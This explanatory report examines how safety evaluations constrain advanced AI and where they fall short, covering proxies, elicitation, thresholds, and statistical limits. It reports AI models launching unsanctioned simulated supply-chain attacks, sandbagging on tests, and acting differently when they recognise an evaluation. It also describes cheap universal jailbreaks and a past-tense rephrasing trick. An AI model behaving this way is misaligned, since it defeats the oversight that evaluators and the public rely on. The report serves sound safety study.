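# Whether evaluations can keep advanced AI systems under control, and what they cannot cover

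## What is a safety evaluation, and how is it meant to keep an AI system under control?

A safety evaluation is a planned test of an AI system whose result is used to help decide whether to keep training the system, let its developer's staff use it, sell access to it, or publish it for anyone to download. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their own products. Governments also run safety evaluations, for instance through the UK's AI Security Institute, as do non-profit groups such as METR and FAR.AI.

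Developers need to test AI systems because training produces abilities that they did not plan and may not notice at first. A large language model gets its abilities from training on enormous amounts of text, not from code written line by line. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive compared this to a car industry in which any new model might turn out to have a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. Just as carmakers would then have to check every model for rockets, AI developers have to check for skills such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon.

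### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when the testers make it try its best. The UK's AI Security Institute published one, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built, with no weakness planted for an attacker to find. The testers switched off the cyber safeguards of three OpenAI models and had each one try to break in without human help. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times out of twelve, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start,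 so the result slightly overstates the model's ability. Because the safeguards were off, the result also doesn't show what a customer could get the public version to do.

A propensity evaluation measures what a system tends to do when it is free to choose. In several incidents in 2026, AI systems attacked real outside targets when told only to complete a cybersecurity test. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested whether it would do the same, and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Other language models simulated the whole computer environment, so no action reached a real machine. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks, including attacks on software that other people's systems depend on, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

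A safeguard evaluation measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring hold up against people who want to misuse a system. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", a reusable trick that gets past the safeguards on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, finding one that worked in every field tested cost $58, and finding one for cyber attacks alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000, but this does not prove that none exists. Expert testers at the AI Security Institute have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, although the time they needed to find one for biological misuse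 rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

Developers need all three kinds because ability causes harm only if someone misuses it or the system pursues aims that its developer and users did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Testers switch safeguards off before measuring ability because, as Anthropic (2023) explained in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, anyone who steals a model can almost certainly train the refusals out of it for less than 1% of the original training cost. It makes sense to test first what the model could do without its safeguards, and then how much work it takes to get around them.

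### From a test to an action

A safety evaluation's score helps control an AI system only if somebody acts on it. Getting from a worry about the system to that action requires a threat model, a proxy task, elicitation, a score, a threshold, a required action, and a person who carries the action out.

The threat model is a specific account of how a system could lead to harm, through whom and by what steps. Anthropic's 2023 policy divides it into who the attackers are and what they want, what sort of attack they would try, which weakness they would exploit, and how likely and how bad the result would be. Every later step depends on these choices, so a developer worried about lone amateurs will build different tests and defences from one worried about foreign intelligence services.

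Since testers cannot carry out the dangerous act itself, they use a proxy task, which is safe and measurable. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop these ideas, described the range of options in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, using weapons as the example. In the ideal experiment, which nobody can run, determined people without expertise would try to make and release an actual weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Testers could instead have volunteers attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to give the model written questions about chemistry and biology, as most testing in 2024 did. A model that fails these questions would probably be a poor adviser to a weapon-maker, but passing them does not show that a model would be useful in the laboratory. *AI Safety Evaluations*, from CSET, a research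 centre at Georgetown University, draws the same distinction between a model's ability to supply information and the value of that information to a malicious actor.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training, and it can completely change an evaluation's result. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, noted that OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed how much better it did when prompted to reason step by step, so earlier tests had underestimated it. The AI Security Institute plots progress through one simulated 32-step attack against the amount of text the model processes, because a model with a larger text budget may get further. The institute also found that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a network called Cooling Tower,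 which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A score therefore applies to one version of a model with one budget and one harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts). Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, count all of these among the basic elements of a capability evaluation.

The next element is the threshold, the level of ability at which a developer has promised stronger protections or a halt. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, set one for the ability to survive and spread without human help. It listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm that would carry a language model agent to undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and crossed the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

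Anthropic set this line below the level of ability that worried it. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. It aimed to leave a gap of about sixfold in effective compute between the line and the dangerous level, so that a model that fell just short of the line at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level.

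Under the same policy, if the protections for the next level were ready, Anthropic would then switch them on and continue. If they were not, it would pause training and study the model. If the model had already overshot, the company would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run and change it. Its chief executive and head of security would also meet to consider deleting the weights. A designated officer had to report to the board every quarter on whether the company was following the policy. Even with such rules and an exact score, people can disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers that have crossed a threshold add protections, check how well they work, and then make that judgment.

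### A worked example

Suppose a fictional developer, Kestrel, has a new model almost ready for sale and wants to know whether it would help criminals break into networks.

| Link | What Kestrel does | How the link could break |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Describes a gang of five without an expert hacker, which uses the model to enter a water company's network and stop its pumps | The harm comes by a route nobody described |
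| Proxy task | Builds 20 simulated company networks, each about a day's work for a professional intruder | The simulations are easier or harder than real networks, where defenders fight back |
| Elicitation | Removes the refusals, adds attack tools and memory, and allows ten attempts per network | Criminals find a better harness than Kestrel's testers did |
| Score | Counts the networks that the model enters at least once: 12 of 20, or 60% | Twenty networks are a small sample, or the model underperforms on purpose ("sandbagging") |
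| Threshold | Compares the score with the 50% in its published framework | The gang could already succeed with a model that scores 40% |
| Required action | Holds back the release until outside attackers have spent 200 hours without finding a universal jailbreak; halts training until the weights are safe from criminal groups | The protections do not work, or nobody yet knows how to build them |
| Person who acts | Gives a safety officer the power to block the release | The chief executive overrules the officer, or the board moves the line |

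In the first run, the model entered only 7 networks with an ordinary chat set-up, a score of 35%, and Kestrel could have stopped testing there and sold it. After two more weeks of elicitation, the model entered 12. The outside attackers then found a universal jailbreak after 30 hours, so Kestrel rebuilt its filters, and a second team spent the full 200 hours without finding one. Kestrel released the model six weeks late.

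The framework's 50% threshold is easy to misread because Kestrel uses Anthropic's old rule, under which at least one success in ten attempts counts as a pass. If the model's chance of success on a single attempt is *p*, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which is 65% when *p* is 10%. Assuming that the networks are equally hard and that attempts are independent, a model needs a *p* of only about 7% to pass half the networks, and Kestrel's model, which passed 60% of them, succeeds in about 9% of single attempts. A company that compared that 9% with the same 50% threshold would have cleared the model. Anthropic's reason for the lenient rule was that a model that succeeds one time in ten can probably be made to succeed much more often with a little work.

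The result also depends partly on chance. If the 20 networks are a fair sample of all the networks Kestrel might have built, 12 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 39% and 78%. Kestrel has good reason to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, but it has not shown that the model did, because the threshold lies inside that range.

### Where the idea came from

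The approach took shape over about sixteen months, beginning in May 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues, 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and institutes, proposed that AI companies routinely test for extreme risks. By "extreme" they meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They proposed testing whether a model had any of nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offence to self-proliferation, and whether it would be inclined to use them for harm. (They called the second kind of test an "alignment evaluation"; this report uses "propensity evaluation".) The results would inform decisions about training, release, security, and what to tell outsiders. The researchers called testing necessary but not sufficient, and warned that too much faith in good results could itself lead companies to release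 risky models. They said a company should delay or pause training after "sufficiently concerning" results, but did not specify how concerning the results would have to be.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, the company's model at the time, on the second level and described the third. Anthropic promised to define the fourth before it trained any third-level model. Its boldest commitment was to pause training whenever its protections fell behind its models.

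A week later METR, which had advised Anthropic and was then called ARC Evals, published a general guide to such policies, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). According to the guide, a good policy states which abilities would be too dangerous, which protections they require, how the developer will test, what it will do if protections fall behind, and how outsiders can check whether it follows the policy. METR did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

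Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment followed in September 2024. It used a plainer name, "if-then commitments", for the whole family of policies, in which a developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying its work if they are not. His example set a "tripwire", or threshold, at the point where a model could give a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months a substantial chance (say, more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Because the primer described the scheme separately from any one company's document, regulators could adopt it too.

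Companies now call these documents frontier safety frameworks, or similar names. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve of them. All twelve describe protections for released models. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the developer to elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. The documents also keep changing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, interprets the latest major version of the oldest framework as relying on flexibility and a "strong argument", and so ultimately on trust.

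### The case for it

The main advantage of a conditional promise is that people who disagree about the future can both accept it. METR had in mind both those who want a moratorium on AI development and those who think it is too early to worry. If the tests are accurate, work stops where dangerous abilities appear and continues where they do not. Neither camp has to win the argument beforehand, because the trigger is something testers observe in an existing model. The two camps still have to agree on where to set the threshold, as Karnofsky conceded. Testing will probably never rule out a dangerous ability completely, and for someone who thinks the danger is huge and close, the framework may never be cautious enough.

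The promise also costs little while models are weak. A developer whose models are below the threshold pays for little besides the tests, and can put off expensive measures, such as security that could resist a foreign intelligence service, until a model warrants them. A blanket rule would require that spending even for harmless systems, while a policy of waiting for accidents would bring the protections in too late. The promise helps a company plan, because the company knows which protections it will need and roughly when. Amodei said that Anthropic's security and red-teaming groups had to hire quickly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the third safety level.

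Evaluations can also provide a common measure. FAR.AI observed that, until recently, companies described their safeguards in their own terms and mostly compared a model with its predecessor. A price to break each of four rival models lets a customer or a government compare them directly. An early proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, explored how rival developers might all stop if one of them discovered a sufficiently dangerous model, which they could hardly do without some agreement on what counts as a discovery. People outside the industry can use the results too. After the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

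It is less clear how far the common measure can be trusted. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) write in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that, as of March 2025, the field had not agreed on what makes an evaluation good. METR's own argument holds only "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate".

### Three meanings of control

People who say that evaluations keep AI "under control" may mean any of three things.

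Control may mean that a developer can keep one particular model from doing serious harm, through refusals, filters, monitoring, secure storage, or a decision not to release it. Evaluations help most directly with this kind of control, because they measure how dangerous the model would be without protections and how well the protections hold.

They may mean control over one developer's conduct. A company could have excellent tests and ignore the results. This kind of control exists to the extent that a bad result changes what the company does, even when it loses money or a lead over its rivals by changing. In the worked example, this control depended on the safety officer, the chief executive and the board, and improving the 20 simulated networks would not have strengthened it.

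Or they may mean control over the danger in the world, which depends on every capable model that a malicious person can reach and every one that might go wrong by itself. FAR.AI expects an attacker to try several other models if one refuses, so that overall safety depends greatly on the models within reach that have the weakest safeguards. Suppose that during Kestrel's six-week delay a competitor releases an equally skilled model whose safeguards cost $58 to break. The gang in Kestrel's threat model will use that one instead. The water company is then no safer, even though Kestrel has kept control of its own model and done what it promised.

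METR recognized in 2023 that if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones raced ahead, the world could end up worse off. It proposed an exception that developers could write into their policies. A company might in some circumstances carry on building if it judged the risk from its rivals' continued work unacceptably high and had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. The company would still be fully complying with its framework while declaring that neither its own model nor the wider danger was under control.

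## What must be true before a passed test shows that a system is safe?

Kestrel's model entered 7 of the 20 simulated networks in the first run, and two weeks later the same model entered 12. The first run showed that the model could enter those seven networks, but not whether it could enter the other thirteen.

Capability evaluations are lopsided in this way. If a model breaks into a network, it can break into that network, and no later argument will change that. If it doesn't, perhaps it lacks the skill, but perhaps the instructions were bad, the time ran out, or the model held back on purpose. (The vocabulary can confuse: a developer passes a test for dangerous abilities when its model fails at the tasks.)

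Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe this as the difference between lower and upper bounds. Tests establish a lower bound, which is a level of ability the model certainly reaches. An upper bound is a level it certainly doesn't exceed. A developer who calls a model safe because it can't do something dangerous needs an upper bound, and Barnett and Thiergart think no test that only observes behaviour can establish one.

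Concluding that a model is safe because it failed our tasks therefore requires extra assumptions. A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), lists three for a model that already exists: the testers considered every relevant threat, the proxy tasks represent the real ones, and elicitation was good enough. It lists seven more for future models. The most important of these are that warning signs appear before the danger and that tests are frequent enough to catch them.

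They judge most of these assumptions separately for misuse and for misalignment. Testers have to find whatever an attacker could find to guard against misuse, and whatever a model pursuing its own aims could find to guard against misalignment.

### Did the testers think of every relevant threat?

For misuse, a developer could justify this assumption by hiring experts in the field and showing that they are at least as inventive as the attackers it worries about. That is believable for lone amateurs but much less so for a foreign intelligence service, whose abilities are secret. Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption is even harder to justify for autonomous systems, which may notice routes to harm that no human has thought of. They give the example of a language model also trained on genomes that spots a biological threat people would miss.

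A threat that nobody thought of is hard for evaluators to notice, because every test on their list still has a score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from safeguard testing, in which researchers got past models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

Researchers can at least count what existing tests cover. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) did this using the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, which lists abilities and tendencies that developers of the most powerful models must assess. The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks, or standard question sets, five of which they had found in leading developers' own reports. They checked a language model's labels against human experts' on a sample of 597 questions, then had the model label the full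 set. No questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. Thirty-one dealt with offensive hacking, 17 with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and more than 100,000 with the tendency to make things up.

It is easy to read too much into the count. MMLU, by far the largest of the six question sets, is a collection of exam questions meant to measure knowledge, and most of the 100,000 are ordinary exam questions on which the method treats a wrong answer as an invention. Prandi and colleagues also left out developers' confidential tests and those of outside specialists such as METR. Some of those tests do cover the missing abilities, as Anthropic's 2023 tasks on surviving and spreading did, so the count does not show that nobody tests for evading oversight. But a regulator or customer who had only these six question sets would have no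 evidence about whether a model can evade oversight, however many questions it had answered.

### Do the proxy tasks stand for the real ones?

A failed proxy task is reassuring only if the dangerous act requires the skill that the proxy measures. Someone who fails a written driving test, for instance, may still be able to drive a car away. Barnett and Thiergart say testers might justify this assumption for misuse if they understand the route to harm as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for autonomous systems, which might reach the same end by a route that doesn't need the tested skill.

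The best evidence on this comes from biology, where researchers have tested models at several degrees of realism. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 leading models were beating human experts on written questions about biological knowledge, laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether that ability would help a beginner at a laboratory bench.

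Between June and August 2025, researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group any biology. Both groups received five goals that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

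The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

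On digital tasks relevant to biosecurity, however, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, according to a study described in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Realism also affects results when models work alone. Models' accuracy fell by 26% to 46% when *LABBench2* (2026) updated an earlier version of the benchmark to require open answers and work with files and sources. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built 149 tasks from changes that scientists had made to published procedures. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34% and 47%.

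In all of these cases, the models looked more useful on the easier test than on the harder one. A developer that switched on protections because of high scores on written questions was therefore erring on the side of caution. The dangerous case is a model that fails the proxy test but could still do the harm. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot, which hints at how that might happen. Someone with such a robot needs less of the manual skill that Hong and colleagues' novices lacked, so a trial of novices doing lab work by hand would be the wrong proxy for that person.

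The novice trial should not be treated as a passed test, and Hong and colleagues rightly advise against using it as a worst-case estimate. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished in either group that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is a kind of upper bound, which is rare in this field, but it applies only to mid-2025 models used by beginners with four hours' training in how to use them.

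### Did the testers draw out everything the model can do?

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests. One part covered buffer overflows, software flaws in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on this part, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt hacking.

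Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the test unrealistically hard because the model was given a whole source file and had to produce a single answer, with no room for reasoning. They built a harness with a code browser, a debugger, a tool for running Python programs and an automatic check of each solution, and allowed up to 16 steps. With this harness, the same model scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 with ten. Barnett and Thiergart describe these results as 5%, 71% and 100% of the flaws exploited, which is slightly imprecise because the scores are averages that include partial credit.

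More attempts alone would not have been enough. With the original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20 in twenty attempts, and all of its solutions were partial. The wording also mattered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with the new harness and twenty attempts, and 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

Newer models still have this problem. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular reported on tests that let recent models work for much longer on private hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which almost any criminal could afford.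 AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, measures the same effect using the "80% time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. On hacking tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure comes from a fitted curve. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the longest task in AISI's tests was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI had added longer tasks by July.

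Sometimes a test score is wrong because of a simple mistake. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a cybersecurity quiz that limited answers to five tokens. The server required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests, and the marking program then searched the error messages for the answer letters A to D. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. Reading a few of the raw outputs would have revealed the mistake.

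The obvious way to justify the assumption is to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did so for six models on five benchmarks outside hacking:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
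| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Testing on a low budget doesn't always understate a model's ability. The medical scores barely moved when the budget grew more than six-hundredfold. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, one model did almost no better on a set of hacking tasks with a much larger budget. But on AISI's own short hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

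If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A score that has levelled off is better evidence, but only about the set-up tested. Glazunov and Brand expected GPT-4 Turbo's score with the original prompt to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts it had, but with their tools it reached 1.00. A model that recognised the test and underperformed on purpose could also produce a flat curve. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do. For misuse, they would settle for testers reliably getting more out of the model than attackers can.

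### How much can a run of clean trials prove?

Even if the testers thought of the right threats, built good proxies and elicited well, chance limits what they can conclude. If a developer runs *n* independent trials and the model's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When no failures occur, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

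After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million uses. If the system failed one of those trials, that limit would rise to about 4,700 per million. Lowering the limit to one failure per million uses would take 3 million trials without a failure. At $10 each, the average for AISI's long hacking runs, those trials would cost $30 million.

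The same arithmetic applies to dangerous abilities, with the model's successes in place of its failures. Ten unsuccessful attempts, the number in Anthropic's 2023 rule, are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per attempt. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will fail all ten 90% of the time, but an attacker who makes 300 attempts at the same task with that model has a 95% chance of at least one success.

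The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 1,000 trials consist of 20 scenarios repeated 50 times each, the developer learns a lot about those 20 scenarios but little about any others. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper limit on the share of scenarios that cause failures is about 14%. And if 1% of a million real uses are of a kind that no trial included, the absence of failures in testing sets no limit on how many of those 10,000 uses could fail.

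Real use differs from tests, often in ways that scores don't reflect. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap" and give three reasons for it: many benchmarks don't measure the ability they claim to, scores don't reliably predict behaviour in the real world, and testers can't anticipate every way a system might fail. In one study they describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Many mature safety-critical industries require systems to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists cannot yet offer robust assurances of that kind for AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published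 six months later, still lists the gap as an open problem.

### Do warning signs come first, and do tests catch them?

Developers also test today's model to decide whether it is safe to train the next one, as Anthropic did when it set its 2023 threshold below the dangerous level. Barnett and Thiergart call the milder skills that are supposed to appear before the dangerous ones "precursor capabilities". This approach works only if a model can't acquire the dangerous ability without the precursor, if the gap between them is wide enough, and if developers run a test within that gap.

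Some abilities fairly predictably come before others. Barnett and Thiergart grant that a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write code with an elaborate hidden backdoor. But to justify assuming such an order in general, a developer would need a theory of which abilities depend on which others, and no such theory exists. Two abilities can also emerge together because both depend on a third. For example, better planning over long tasks might let a model pass the warning test and carry out the real attack in the same generation.

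A developer needs to know how fast ability grows to decide how often to test, but the estimates have been unstable. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the revised projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

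Suppose the warning sign is success at two-hour tasks and the danger begins at eight-hour tasks, two doublings away. The interval between them is 16 months on the November estimate, so testing once a year is enough, but it is only a little over 9 months on the February estimate, so an annual test could miss it entirely. AISI later found that the trend for the past year's models was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the same factor applied to the February estimate, the interval would shrink to just under six months, and even a test every six months could miss it.

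These horizons are rough. The AI Security Institute (AISI) timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and the tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs. A track record of accurate forecasts would help to justify the assumption, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that there may not be many generations of models left in which to build one. AISI has suggested an easier approach, treating elicitation experiments as forecasts, because what today's model can do with a large budget and a good harness may indicate what a later one will do easily.

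### Margins, access and cautious thresholds

Developers have answers to these doubts, and each works under certain conditions. One is a safety margin like Anthropic's, which works when ability grows smoothly and the developer measures that growth in the right units. A margin measured in training compute doesn't protect against better elicitation, since GPT-4 Turbo's score went from 0.05 to 1.00 without further training. The margin has to cover the gains from any harness that people build after release, and nobody knows how large those gains will be.

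A stronger answer, at least for misuse, is to give testers better access than attackers have. Testers can work with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and train it further on the dangerous task, while outsiders can use the model only through a monitored service. The developer then needs to be confident only that attackers will do worse than its testers did, and doesn't need a true upper bound on what the model can do.

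*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review, quotes one developer's promise to match its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers in its threat models. It grades the promise at 75% and asks for more detail on those resources. The testers' advantage is small over a state with its own experts, and it disappears if the attackers obtain the weights. It also doesn't help with misalignment, where there is no outside attacker to outdo.

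Barnett and Thiergart recommend conservative thresholds, much lower than reliable tests would require, with a commitment to halt once a model crosses one. If Kestrel had set its threshold at 30%, the first score of 35% would have stopped the release. But a 30% threshold would not have stopped a model that scored 5% and could have scored 100%. Lowering a threshold makes up for errors in testing only if the errors are smaller than the amount it was lowered by.

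Cautious thresholds also produce false alarms. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Hong and colleagues later found no significant benefit to novices from models of that period. If that was a false alarm, it caused fairly little disruption, since the companies still released the models. Halting training is far more disruptive, which makes it more tempting to explain the result away. Barnett and Thiergart expect developers facing a halt to try quick, incomplete fixes, or to argue that the science of testing is too young to justify stopping.

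### Should development stop where nobody can justify the assumptions?

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and the justification for each, so that outside experts can review them. Under their proposal, development of a high-risk system should continue only if those experts judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". A good reason to put the burden on the developer is that if a model counts as safe until somebody demonstrates a danger, companies that test less carefully find fewer dangers and can move faster.

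The objection is that no developer could meet this standard. Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well, and that they don't know how anyone would justify some of them for autonomous systems. A condition that nobody can satisfy amounts to a moratorium, and its supporters ought to defend it as one, including against the worry that less careful rivals would carry on. When Barnett and Thiergart ask what should be done instead of evaluations, they write, "Unfortunately, we do not have an adequate answer." As partial improvements, they suggest giving auditors the same access as the developer, strengthening security, monitoring for signs of misalignment, and doing more research.

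They could reply that an engineer who can't calculate whether a bridge will hold isn't allowed to open it, however unfair the requirement feels. The strength of that argument depends on how likely the next model is to cause a catastrophe. The tests can't settle how likely that is, because the dispute is about what the tests might have missed. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because early action may be ineffective or even harmful, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

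Parts of the proposal are easier to defend than the whole. Barnett and Thiergart think that a developer with enough expertise, effort and security might justify the assumptions for misuse, so a strict standard there would not have to stop all development. Developers could also be required to declare their assumptions without a halt. Kestrel could state publicly that it expects no criminal gang to have a better harness than its own, that its 20 networks resemble a water company's, and that nobody will steal the weights. If a gang with a better harness appeared six months later, everyone would know that the 60% had been too low.

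## What if the model behaves differently when it is tested?

Kestrel's engineers could build 20 networks that resemble a water company's in every way they can think of and still get a misleading score if the model recognised the networks as simulations and acted differently there. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Testers who forget a threat or set too small a budget can fix the mistake with more work, but more tests of the same kind don't help if the model can recognise each new one as easily as the last.

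### A switch that stays off during tests

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) works out how large the resulting error can be when testers see only a model's inputs and outputs. Srivastava imagines a model with an internal switch that is on with probability at most ε (epsilon) in tests and at least δ (delta) in real use, where δ is larger than ε. Whenever the switch is off, the model's outputs are identical to a safe model's.

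This set-up doesn't require the model to intend anything. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test drives included hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. Similarly, the behavior of a model that acts on its recognition of tests depends on a condition that differs between testing and use.

Suppose the switch has a 1 in 100,000 chance (ε) of coming on in each test question and a 1 in 100 chance (δ) in each real use, and the model does harm every time it is on and never otherwise. If a developer asks 10,000 test questions, the chance that the switch stays off throughout is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. In a million real uses, the switch comes on and the model does harm about 10,000 times. For 10,000 clean trials, the 3/*n* rule gives a limit of 300 failures per million uses. That is too low by a factor of more than 30, because the rule assumes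 that tests resemble use.

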